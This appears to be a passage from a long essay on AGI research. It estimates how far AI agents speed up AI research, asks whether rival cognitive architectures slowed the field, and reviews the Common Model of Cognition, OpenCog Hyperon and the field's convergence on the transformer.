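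The company has also described a possible future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. To reach 10,000, the steps that still need a person at the old speed could make up no more than 1% of the job. To reach 100,000, they could make up no more than 0.1%. The human share might shrink that much if people stop checking most of what agents do, or if agents become good enough at checking one another.

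### Agents that improve the next agents

Better agents could also speed up the research that produces better agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing if the product of three quantities were greater than 1. The first is the return to research, λ/β, which they put at about 1. The second is how much better algorithms improve the models, measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third, and the least known, is how much research gets done for each extra point.

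With a return of 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. The 4.5 points must therefore double research effort together, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, so the loop would be strong enough if switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in spring 2026, when its models were roughly 16 points ahead of those of early 2025. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure were two, the gain would be about 4% per point.

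Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining depends on a figure they treat as very uncertain. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an estimate that covers only the first stage of training. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that covers the whole process and puts the improvement at ten times a year. If efficiency improved that fast while research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the gain needed would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% that the engineers' reports imply. So a reader should think the acceleration has already begun if, and only if, they accept both the faster estimate and the engineers' reports.

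Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to human-level AI. Agents improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making training code more efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for a loop that accelerates those abilities while broader ones lag. The loop could also stall. If two necessary steps each use half the computing, and agents get one of them to use almost none, the whole process still needs about half as much computing as before, and it won't improve much further until somebody makes the other step more efficient.

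### Repricing a person-year estimate

The 400 person-years in the earlier example might consist of 240 for coding and 160 for deciding what to try, judging results and checking work. Agents that made the coding ten times as fast would cut the total to 184 person-years, so the 50 people would finish in under four years instead of eight. If checking the extra code took another 40 person-years, the total would be 224 and the project would take about four and a half years.

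The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in August, at the prices the company charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. Goertzel allowed $130,000 a year for an entire employee in 2010. At Goertzel's figure, the 216 person-years saved would be worth about $28 million, and agents for the remaining 184 would cost about the same, so the project would finish sooner but save almost no money. At the $3.1 million per employee that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent in 2025, the 216 person-years would be worth about $670 million.

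All of this assumes that the 160 person-years are known. If human-level AI still needs an idea that nobody has had, the search for that idea belongs to the part of the work where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made no substantial progress.

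## Did the division into rival approaches slow the field?

If human-level AI still needs ideas that nobody has had, it matters how researchers divide the search for them. Since the 1970s some researchers have complained that too many small groups work on separate pieces or incompatible designs, and that a better-organised field would have got further. Others think the variety has been useful.

### Work that doesn't add up

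The best-known complaint is about psychology. Allen Newell, a psychologist and a founder of AI, made it in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), his invited commentary on a symposium's papers. He praised the papers as some of the best work in the field but said he couldn't see how they would ever add up to an account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either/or questions, such as nature versus nurture, that drove their experiments. He doubted that thirty more years of the same work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty questions, would make anything clearer.

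One of Newell's examples concerned people who hear different items in each ear at the same time. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists had first explained this 18 years earlier and had since written hundreds of papers about it. Newell had just read another explanation in *Science* and was confident that it would not settle the matter.

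Newell thought the trouble was that people can do the same task by different methods, so anyone can reinterpret an experiment by proposing a new method. He suggested that psychologists write programs that carry out a whole experimental task, study one complex activity such as chess in full, or build a single program that does many small tasks, including a standard intelligence test. In his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he called for theories that cover all of human thought, since "it is one mind that minds them all". His example was Soar, a cognitive architecture he had developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

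According to *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995), Newell had not dealt with the difficulties that troubled psychology's grand theories of the 1930s. A working program also needs many details unrelated to the theory behind it, which makes it hard to know what the program's successes and failures show.

People who use Newell's essay against AI tend to leave out its ending, where he said that AI did have "the ingredients of accumulation". New programs kept doing everything the earlier ones had done and more.

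The historian Pamela McCorduck was gloomier about AI. Wolff (2021), in *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them*, quotes her account, in which the pioneers' goals came to seem unreachable and the field broke into subfields such as vision, robotics and language processing that would "hardly have anything to say to each other for years to come". Researchers in each subfield settled for smaller advances that they could measure. Wolff also quotes two IBM authors who said that even their own company's specialists in different sensing technologies didn't interact. Like Newell, Wolff has his own unified system to promote.

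In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson describe a similar split between AI and cognitive science. Both fields began with an interest in minds of any kind, but AI retreated into computer science and cognitive science into human psychology. They also object that researchers treat learning from one example, transferring a skill to a new task and learning throughout a lifetime as separate topics. Wang and colleagues think these are aspects of a single ability, and that studying them separately makes AGI harder to reach.

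### Few people on the direct route

Peter Voss, who claims to have built a toddler-level system cheaply, thinks the main problem is that hardly anyone is trying to build AGI. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) estimate that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on it. They count research as direct work if it is a clearly identified step in a detailed overall plan for AGI. They say that very little AI research qualifies, and that research on generative models like those behind ChatGPT does not.

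Nobody can write a detailed plan while the main ideas are missing, so this criterion excludes anyone who is looking for those ideas. It also excludes OpenAI's work on language models, although OpenAI has said since its early years that it aims to build AGI. Thousands of people now work on AGI if we count everyone with that declared aim, and the number is still tiny by Voss's criterion only because he has already decided that their method is wrong.

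His account of incentives is more convincing. Academics get credit for publishing, and companies need impressive demonstrations or a victory over human players to attract their next investment. Most groups try to beat existing benchmarks because it is easier to work on something they already know how to improve. Voss and Jovanović expect early AGI systems to do very poorly on those benchmarks and on advanced IQ tests, so a team with the right idea could appear to be failing. That may be true, but it also means a bad score would never count against their own approach. Goertzel's defence of his half-built design had the same weakness.

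Voss and Jovanović also describe a "Narrow AI Trap" that can catch even a well-funded team with a good plan. People want to show progress quickly, so they use their own intelligence to solve the problem in front of them instead of building a system that could work out a solution. Deep Blue is a clear example, because its programmers and the grandmasters who advised them supplied much of its knowledge of chess. Voss and Jovanović don't try to measure how often this happens.

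### Counting the projects

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of cognitive architectures at around 300. They found 195 through earlier surveys, online catalogues and a literature search. They studied 84 that had a working implementation, most of which also had several peer-reviewed papers and a practical use. Of the architectures they studied, 49 were still active.

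Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that only a small number of the architectures explicitly aim at AGI, and they name about seven, including Soar, ACT-R and Goertzel's CogPrime, so the 49 are not all rival routes to it. Many of the others model one part of thinking, such as attention or emotion. One handles music, and another inspects surfaces for defects.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted AGI projects in 2017 and again in 2020. The later count, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), used a wider search and worked out how many projects the first count had missed.

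| | 2017, first count | 2017, revised | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects in private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Projects in universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Projects with about 5 full-time staff or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Projects with about 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The count rose from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 almost entirely because the researchers searched more thoroughly. They added a database of companies and a site where programmers share code, which turned up 25 of the 39 projects new to the list. The actual number of projects rose by two, with some closing and others opening. In 2020, 32 of the projects were based in the United States, five in China and four in Britain.

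Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it said it was building AGI or did research towards something people would regard as AGI. It also needed some visible activity within three years, even just a website update. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They explained that deep learning would otherwise have dominated the results. DeepMind and OpenAI therefore counted as AGI projects, while Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory at the time, counted as narrow AI.

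The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and the related Blue Brain. Taken literally, the survey's size bands put the other 68 at about 400 to 1,000 full-time people in total. Merging all 68 would have produced a laboratory no bigger than Anthropic was at the end of 2024.

Some of the projects were also linked. Goertzel led two, Henry Markram had started two, and a researcher from Pei Wang's project had set up another. Fitzgerald and colleagues took such links as a sign that parts of the community were cooperating.

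### What did the division cost?

Critics of the division mention duplicated work, incompatible software and the lack of a common test. The evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others.

Some duplication is almost certain. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey normally included only architectures with their own mechanisms for perception, attention, choosing actions, memory and learning, so dozens of groups each built all five. Nobody seems to have measured the waste. If, hypothetically, each of the 49 active projects spent ten person-years on parts that one shared version could have supplied, sharing would have saved 480 person-years, nearly three times what Goertzel's 2010 plan needed. But this saving depends on one kind of memory suiting every group, and the groups disagreed about how memory works. The leading laboratories duplicate one another's work at far greater expense,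 each training similar models without sharing the code, yet their models have improved quickly.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 33 of the 72 projects published at least some of their code, five more supplied it on request, and 34 did neither. Even published code could be hard to reuse. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often couldn't tell from a group's papers whether an ability came from the architecture itself or from code written for one demonstration, and another group hoping to borrow that ability would have had the same problem. Some researchers have proposed shared frameworks to fix this, but it is unclear whether incompatible software held anyone up for long. Deep-learning researchers used several incompatible packages in the 2010s, and a useful method published in one soon appeared in the others.

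The case for a common test is stronger. Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that architectures started from such different assumptions that they were difficult to compare. Newell had drawn up criteria for a theory of the mind, such as using language, learning and working in real time, and the cognitive scientist Ron Sun published a different list. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere proposed judging every complete theory by Newell's criteria. They suggested an objective measure for each criterion but admitted that their attempts varied in success. John Anderson also leads ACT-R, one of the competing architectures.

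ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs from the same large collection, gave computer vision a better way to compare approaches. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto missed the right label in its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants were using neural networks. The groups switched because they could all see the same scores, without having merged or agreed on a design in advance. This is close to what Newell had liked about AI in 1973.

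Voss's objection to benchmarks still applies, because the winning program could only label pictures. But the method behind it was far more general than the contest required. Chess was also a shared test, and the method that worked for it led to very little else. A shared test can quickly unite a field around an approach without showing whether that approach leads to general intelligence.

### Variety as insurance

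When nobody knows which design will work, there is a good argument for trying several. Suppose, using invented odds, that one pooled project would have a 40% chance of building human-level AI, and that splitting its money among four teams would give each a 20% chance. If the teams' chances are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 59%. Society would be better off with the four teams as long as each had more than about a 12% chance.

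The result depends on the teams failing for different reasons. If all four rely on the same assumption, such as that a mind can be built out of explicit logical rules, each team still has a 20% chance overall, but they all fail if the assumption is wrong.

| Chance that the shared assumption is right | Each team's chance if it is right | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 20% | 59% |
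| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |

In the bottom row, four teams are hardly better than one, and the chance that at least one succeeds has fallen from 59% to well below the pooled project's 40%. A pooled project that relied on the same doubtful assumption could not have a 40% chance either, since it would fail whenever the assumption was wrong. A field protects itself by testing different assumptions, and one large institute could test several if its managers allowed it.

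By that standard, the AGI projects were less varied than you might expect from how many there were. Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation project were rivals, but both relied on logic. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's timeline shows a burst of architectures built on explicit symbols from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and after 2000 most new ones combined symbols with other methods. Designs without symbols, including those modelled on networks of neurons, remained a relatively small group throughout.

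The methods behind today's strongest models came largely from people outside the groups that called themselves AGI researchers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the standard way of training neural networks in 1986, when governments and companies were putting large sums into logic-based AI. Machine translation researchers developed attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word to the others. The transformer also came out of work on translation, and several of its inventors worked at Google Brain, which Fitzgerald and colleagues classed as narrow. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because it had no unified framework, but they expected it to play some part in later architectures.

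If the field's money had been pooled in the mid-1980s, it would probably have gone to logic-based AI, which Japan's government and the American companies behind Cyc were already funding. Neural-network researchers would then have had to join a project whose leaders didn't believe in their method or work without funding. This is the best historical evidence for supporting rival approaches, but it is a single case, and we know about it because the outsiders turned out to be right.

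People who wanted AGI did matter later. OpenAI, a declared AGI project, bet most heavily on making transformers much larger, partly because it thought they might become general. Researchers without that goal had less reason to spend millions of dollars finding out. So Voss has a point that people's goals matter, even if he would not choose OpenAI as the example.

The subfields that McCorduck described have since largely come back together. Researchers in language, vision and speech all adopted the transformer within a few years because it did well on each subfield's tests, and a single model can now handle text, images and sound. In McCorduck's account, the field split after its goals came to seem unreachable, and Fitzgerald and colleagues also say that the difficulty of AGI pushed most researchers towards narrower work. If they are right, the division was largely a result of slow progress.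 It may still have delayed some discoveries, though a united field in 1985 would have had the same slow computers.

### Are generative models off the path?

In 2023 Voss and Jovanović thought language models were extremely unlikely to become AGI with relatively minor enhancements. They argued that the models make things up, cannot reason robustly and acquire almost all of their knowledge before anyone uses them, whereas an AGI would have to keep learning as it works.

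The claim about reasoning now looks wrong. The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic use in their own research could hardly do that work without reasoning, even if the companies overrate them. But the prediction hasn't failed, because the enhancements since 2023 have not been minor. Laboratories have trained models to work through problems step by step and have connected them to tools that let them act on their own for hours.

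Sceptics can also reply that the models do best where people have already defined the task and a way to score it, as one would expect from Voss's trap. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research failed at exactly the parts nobody had defined for them.

The lack of continual learning is the objection to language models that has held up best. Although products now save notes between sessions, a model's parameters normally stay the same while it works. Defenders of language models can answer that a machine doesn't have to learn the way people do, and that good notes and frequent retraining might be enough for any job. A project lasting many months would be a fair test of whether human-level work requires learning on the job, because a person gets much better at the work over that time. But nobody can yet measure models reliably on tasks that long.

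Voss and Jovanović call cognitive architectures, Voss's own approach, the most direct path to AGI, but they concede that none has shown enough commercial promise for wide adoption or generous funding. They blame this partly on the architectures themselves, which they say are too modular and inefficient and lack a deep theory of learning. By their account, more money alone would not have been enough.

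The present concentration on language models could still be a mistake. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are competitors, but they will all fall short if language models can't reach human level. Suppose language models have a 70% chance of getting there and an unrelated approach has an independent 5% chance. (Both figures are again invented.) Funding the second approach as well would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 70% to 71.5%. That would be a bargain if the team cost a few million dollars a year, compared with the many billions spent on computing, but so far there isn't much evidence that any particular alternative has even a 5% chance.

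## What would a shared architecture be, and has sharing one helped?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all build on the transformer, although no committee chose it. Other researchers have tried to choose a common basis. Some wanted an agreed theory of what a mind needs, some a software platform that many groups could build on, and some a set of milestones that each group could approach in its own way.

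### An agreed theory

The best-known theory of this kind is the Common Model of Cognition. It grew out of a 2013 symposium whose participants noticed how much their cognitive architectures had in common. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom then compared three of them: Laird's Soar, Rosenbloom's newer Sigma, and ACT-R, which Lebiere had worked on since 1991. In 2017 they published the overlap as *A Standard Model of the Mind*, borrowing "Standard Model" from particle physics. Researchers now call it the Common Model.

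The Common Model of Cognition includes a feature only if researchers agree that a humanlike mind must have it. According to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025), the model makes sixteen assumptions about how its parts work and doesn't have to be detailed enough to run as a program. Gaps often mark places where researchers still need a consensus, so a missing feature isn't necessarily unimportant, according to USC ICT's *2017 Symposium*, the web page for a later meeting about the model.

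The model has parts for perception and movement, a working memory that holds the current situation and goals, and two long-term memories, procedural for skills and declarative for facts. Suppose somebody asks such a system for seven times eight. Perception puts the question into working memory. Procedural memory matches its rules against the contents of working memory and selects a single action, here a request to declarative memory, which puts "56" into its own section of working memory. On the next cycle procedural memory selects another action, and the system says the answer. In people each cycle takes roughly 50 milliseconds, according to the 2017 article, and longer thinking is a chain of these cycles. The system learns automatically as it runs, by storing new facts, turning repeated sequences into single rules and favouring actions that have worked before.

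Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller had earlier proposed a "generic architecture" for humanlike minds that combined ideas from several systems. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) recount in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* that the inventors of the Common Model thought this favoured completeness over agreement. It is easier to agree on what several systems have in common than on a combination of their ideas, but the common part gives a builder less guidance.

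The agreement is also narrower than "common" suggests. Laird and Rosenbloom built Soar with Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon University, and ACT-R comes from the same university. Three architectures with closely related histories might share an assumption because it is right or because the same people taught it.

Later additions to the model show where the agreement ends. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would extend it to cover reasoning about one's own thinking. The paper describes a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, closing the door after each item and reopening it for the next. When its instructor tells it to do better, it recalls what it did, notices that it kept returning to the same situation, imagines leaving the door open, and learns not to close it while there is more to store. To do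 this, the robot needs a record of past events, a way to imagine situations without mistaking them for real ones, and information about how its own modules are performing.

| Proposed feature | ACT-R | Sigma | Soar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from existing module buffers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signal that procedural memory can't choose an action | No | Yes | Yes |
| Built-in hypothetical situations | No, programmers use a convention | Yes | Yes |
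| Separate memory for past events | No, only some of its functions | No, only some of its functions | Yes |

The 2017 model recorded what the three architectures already shared. This one recommends features that some of them lack, so ACT-R's developers would have to change their system to conform. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding two modules, one for emotion and one for assessing the system's own state.

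### Testing the theory on brains

Researchers have tested the Common Model mostly with brain scans. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They assigned each part of the model to a brain region, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex, and tested whether the model's connections predicted how activity in one region affects the others.

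The method, Dynamic Causal Modelling, uses the equation dy/dt = Ay + Cx, where y is the activity of the regions, x is what happens in the task, C specifies which regions the task affects directly, and A holds the strength of each connection between regions. A theory of the brain's wiring determines which entries of A may differ from zero. The researchers fitted the equation under the Common Model's wiring and under six alternatives, three that passed activity through a hierarchy of regions and three that passed everything through one central hub. The Common Model did far better than all six on every task.

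In *The Structured Mind at Rest*, Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) repeated the comparison on 168 people lying still with no task. With no task events to put into x, they used eight artificial slow waves and let each one affect every region. This made it as easy as possible to explain the activity without any particular wiring, but the Common Model still outperformed the alternatives.

These results are respectable, but they have limits. Sibert and colleagues point out that the method can only compare theories that researchers supply, and cannot find one in the data. All seven candidates had the same five components, so the tests compared only the connections between them, and the Common Model is itself roughly a hub design with an extra link from perception to action. All three of the model's originators also co-wrote the first study. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive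 architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, started from the data instead and found a network that shared many of the model's connections. This helps with the reliance on theories that researchers supply, but not with the choice of components.

The emotion extension has been less successful. At a MathPsych conference in July 2026, Catherine Sibert and Andrea Stocco reported a comparison of several ways emotion might enter the network. The simplest, in which emotional content enters only through perception, did not differ significantly from the others. They concluded that researchers need better measures of emotional signals to tell the accounts apart.

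The model has been useful to neuroscientists, who need a small, plausible network before they can estimate any single connection. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, used it this way. But a good map of brain connections doesn't tell an engineer how to build a machine with the same abilities, and no AGI project has shown that following the model sped up its work.

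### Do the architectures really agree?

In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord doubted that there was a consensus to record. They complained that the model left out consciousness. They also argued, more relevantly for shared designs, that matching the "boxes and arrows" in two diagrams does not prove that the two architectures have converged.

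Bello and Bringsjord wanted mathematical proof that the architectures agree, and their main example was working memory. Each buffer in ACT-R holds one chunk of information, while Soar's working memory has no fixed limit. Soar's rules can test everything in working memory at once, but ACT-R has to retrieve stored items one by one before its rules can use them. The Common Model represents both arrangements with a single working memory, even though they lead to different predictions about how much a person can keep in mind and how long it takes to use it.

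De los Riscos and colleagues have now proposed a language in which someone could attempt one. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. Here the objects are architectures and the maps are translations between them. Two architectures have the same structure if there are translations in each direction that exactly undo each other.

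Their description of an architecture has three layers. The first, which they call syntax, covers how modules connect. The second covers how the system organises knowledge, and the third sets conditions that any working version must meet. They explain the first two with a car assembly line. The axle must go on before the wheels, so that order belongs to the syntax. Whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts belongs to the knowledge layer, and changing it does not affect the order. Two AI systems could likewise share a cycle of perceiving, inferring, acting and learning while storing what they know in quite different ways.

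Applying this to the Common Model would force people to say exactly what they mean by agreement. Soar creates a special state when it can't choose an action. A translation would have to map that state to something in ACT-R, which has no built-in equivalent. The translation would either fail or map a built-in mechanism to a programmer's convention, and researchers could then argue about whether that counts as agreement.

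Nobody has done this yet for Soar and ACT-R. The case studies cover reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), a version of it that represents causes, an approach that learns reusable "schemas", and AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run in full. None of them is a language model. The working paper mostly describes architectures and leaves performance for later, so for now it could show that two designs differ but not which is better. That makes it more useful for settling arguments like Bello and Bringsjord's than for deciding what to fund.

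*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) warned that adopting a model too early could marginalize promising approaches, though it conceded that without a unifying framework, AI researchers each describe a different part of the subject without seeing the whole. It also found the comparison with physics weak, because researchers had not agreed on which elements a model of the mind should contain, or at what level of detail, and no laws of symmetry would make such a model predictive.

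### A common platform

Groups that agree on a theory can still each write their own software. OpenCog Hyperon, which succeeds the system that Goertzel hoped would become an artificial toddler, is an attempt to share the software as well. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as mostly a from-scratch rewrite that keeps the old system's principles. It is meant to let many kinds of algorithm, written by different people, work on the same knowledge.

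The shared store is the Atomspace. An atom can be a single symbol, such as "Ben", or an expression made of other atoms, such as "Ana is a parent of Ben". Expressions can contain other expressions, so the store can hold statements about statements, for example that somebody doubts that Ana is Ben's parent. Programs are atoms too. In MeTTa, the programming language the project designed for the store, a program consists largely of rules for replacing one expression with another.

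Suppose the Atomspace holds the facts that Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Cleo's, together with a rule that a person's grandparent is the parent of their parent. To find Cleo's grandparent, the MeTTa interpreter looks for a rule that matches the question and replaces the question with "the parent of the parent of Cleo". It looks up Cleo's parent, Ben, and then Ben's parent, Ana. If the Atomspace listed a second parent for Cleo, the interpreter would follow both and return every grandparent it found. Because the rule is itself an atom, another program could find it, test it against examples and rewrite it.

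Goertzel's design relies on this to make separate algorithms cooperate, which he calls cognitive synergy. For example, a household robot might need to predict whether a door will open. A reasoning algorithm starts from facts about doors, each marked with a probability and a degree of confidence. Because the store may hold millions of facts, an attention algorithm scores each one for importance, and the reasoning algorithm uses only those with high scores. It can't finish the prediction because no rule connects the door's handle to its lock. A learning algorithm then searches the stored records of past attempts for a small program that predicts which doors opened, and writes it into the Atomspace as new atoms. The reasoning algorithm uses this new rule to finish its prediction. If the prediction proves right, the rule's importance rises and the system will try it sooner next time.

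Someone adding an algorithm needs to know how to read and write atoms, but not how the other algorithms work. A group with a new idea about learning could add it without building its own memory and reasoner, which would address the duplication that critics of the AGI field complain about. Language models can be included too. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) argues that improving them step by step won't lead to human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing, but that they could be a significant component of a system that does get there. In Hyperon, a neural network can act as another store that answers queries from the rest of the system.

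Components that share a format may still not cooperate usefully. A neural network's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and very little of it can be neatly converted into atoms. The reasoner also has to be able to use what the learner wrote. If the learner's program predicts doors from a mixture of forty measurements, the reasoner may be able to run it but not combine it with the rest of its knowledge. Searching a large store for matching expressions can also be slow, and fast chips for neural networks are badly suited to it.

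SingularityNET, a blockchain-based AI venture that Goertzel leads, released an early test version of Hyperon in 2024. Much of the work since then has gone into making the store and the language faster, and by 2026 there were several implementations of MeTTa. The project has working software and demonstrations, but it hasn't published results showing that Hyperon is near human-level ability or that its algorithms achieve more together than a leading language model does alone.

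Hyperon is also the latest in a line of systems by Goertzel, after Webmind, the Novamente Cognition Engine and the first OpenCog. Anyone who had built on an earlier one would have had to move their work to the next or abandon it. Goertzel and colleagues concede that "branded software systems" matter less technically than they seem to, and more for marketing and attracting people. A platform does need people, but outside groups have little reason to go to the trouble of adopting one until it does something their own software can't.

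### Common milestones

Sam Adams, Itamar Arel and the other participants in the roadmap published in 2012 asked for less. Their designs were too different for them to lay out a single route to human-level AI, so they agreed on situations in which anybody's system could show what it had learned:

- learning to play a wide range of video games;
- learning in a preschool, real or virtual;
- reading a text and answering questions about it;
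- understanding a story or scene and retelling it;
- attending school, from the first years to the last;
- walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

Each scenario was meant to need many abilities at once, so that a narrow trick wouldn't be enough. Making coffee in a strange kitchen, for example, takes perception, movement, planning, and some knowledge of where people keep their cups. The participants also expected any group to learn something useful from partial success, whatever its architecture. Letting groups keep their own architectures was a sensible compromise, because the field had no evidence for choosing among designs and might have settled on the wrong one.

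But the scenarios never became a contest. Nobody issued a standard set of kitchens or a school curriculum with published scores, as the ImageNet organisers had done with photographs, so a group that did well on its own version of a scenario gave its rivals no reason to change their methods. Language models have since become very good at the reading scenario without going through the preschool scenario, and their developers were not following the roadmap. The coffee test, which needs a robot, has proved much harder.

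### The agreement that nobody planned

Before 2017, most language researchers used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Such a network must process the first 999 words before the thousandth, so adding chips does little to speed up its work on a single text. The transformer compares all the words in a passage at once during training. The number of comparisons grows quickly with length, from about a million for a thousand words to about a hundred million for ten thousand, but a graphics chip can do many of them in parallel. Google's original transformer beat the best published results on an English–French translation test after training for three and a half days on eight chips.

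Other language researchers switched to transformers over the next two years, and by 2020 attention was central to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a free library that let programmers load any of the main transformers with a few lines of code. In 2022 Nvidia introduced the H100, a chip with circuits designed to speed up transformers.

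Sharing an architecture helped because groups could use each other's improvements. Suppose ten groups each find a different trick that cuts the cost of training by 20%. Each group's cost falls to 80% of the original if their designs are incompatible, but to 0.8^10, or about 11%, if they share one design, publish their tricks, and the tricks combine without interfering. One such trick is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. It changed how a chip moves data while computing attention, without changing the results, and trained a standard language model 15% faster than the previous record. Anyone with a transformer could use it, and within a couple of years most developers did.

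The leading laboratories now keep many of their techniques secret, so they no longer get the full benefit of sharing. They still use the same chips and much of the same underlying software, and they draw on a common pool of staff who can move between companies and be useful in the first week.

### What it may have crowded out

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers got a similar result with a handful of graphics chips. Manufacturers had developed those chips for video games, and without that market neural networks might have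 taken longer to succeed.

The same thing can happen to a new design today. Suppose that transformers get 40% of a chip's top speed, after years of work by thousands of engineers, and that a new design gets 10% because nobody has written good software for it. If the new design needs half as many operations, it will still take twice as long to train, and it would need a quarter as many to match the transformer's training time. Its inventors could write better software, but they would have to pay for that before knowing whether the design works at a large scale. Hooker's example was capsule networks, a proposal for helping vision systems represent how parts make up a whole, which used operations that ran badly on existing chips.

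Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and now runs research at Sakana AI in Tokyo, told a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers. He said money and competition had made researchers explore less than they did when he and his colleagues found the design. He has a competing idea to promote, but a 2020 study by Joel Klinger and colleagues had already found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing even as the number of papers grew rapidly.

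Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, make the complaint on behalf of cognitive architectures. They argue that forty years of knowledge about how a mind's parts fit together has become "effectively invisible" to the people now driving AGI development, who judge progress by benchmarks and revenue. They offer no working system, and they acknowledge that some researchers have applied this knowledge to language models. One such scheme, CoALA, describes an AI agent in terms very close to the Common Model's, with a working memory, several long-term memories and a repeated cycle of choosing an action. Agents that save notes to a file and look them up later already follow that pattern. Many of their developers probably arrived at it by trial and error, so the older work might have saved them some time, though it is hard to say how much.

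There is also evidence that the transformer didn't win by luck. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks, at several sizes. The number of operations needed for a given result fell between 2012 and 2023, and they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the savings they could explain. They also estimated that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Because they counted operations rather than hours, the transformer's better fit with the chips can't be the whole explanation. That fit may still have contributed, because studying and refining the transformer at large scale was affordable only on chips that suited it.

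The common design also hasn't shut out every rival. In 2023 Tri Dao, who had earlier made attention faster, published Mamba with Albert Gu. Mamba avoids comparing every word with every other, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. IBM and several other companies have since released models that combine Mamba-style layers with transformer layers to save memory. These designs succeeded partly because they run on the same chips and can reuse much of the same software. An approach like Hyperon, which needs fast searches through a changing web of symbols, can reuse far less of that hardware and software.

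### Before the results or after them

Researchers agreed on the transformer design after seeing its results, as they had agreed on a design after the ImageNet contest. But they already used the same graphics chips, programming libraries and translation contests, which let the Google team build its model quickly and let everyone else see that it was better. Once most researchers had switched, the common design sped up progress because one group's improvement worked for all of them.

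The Common Model also followed progress, as its own contributors say. UQAM's biography page *Christian Lebiere* calls it an effort to "consolidate and formalize" the results of a 50-year research programme. Hyperon tries to reverse the order by offering a common platform first and hoping that people will get results by building on it. That isn't hopeless, because somebody has to build a platform before anyone can use it. Google released its TensorFlow library in 2015, two years before the transformer, and it quickly became popular. But TensorFlow helped people train neural networks, which already worked, and using it didn't require accepting a theory of the mind.

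Paying for common tools and tests is therefore much safer for a funder than paying for a common design. If a test is poor, researchers can replace it while continuing their own work. If everybody has built on the wrong architecture, they will have to start again, and the chips and software they have already bought will make the alternatives look worse than they are.

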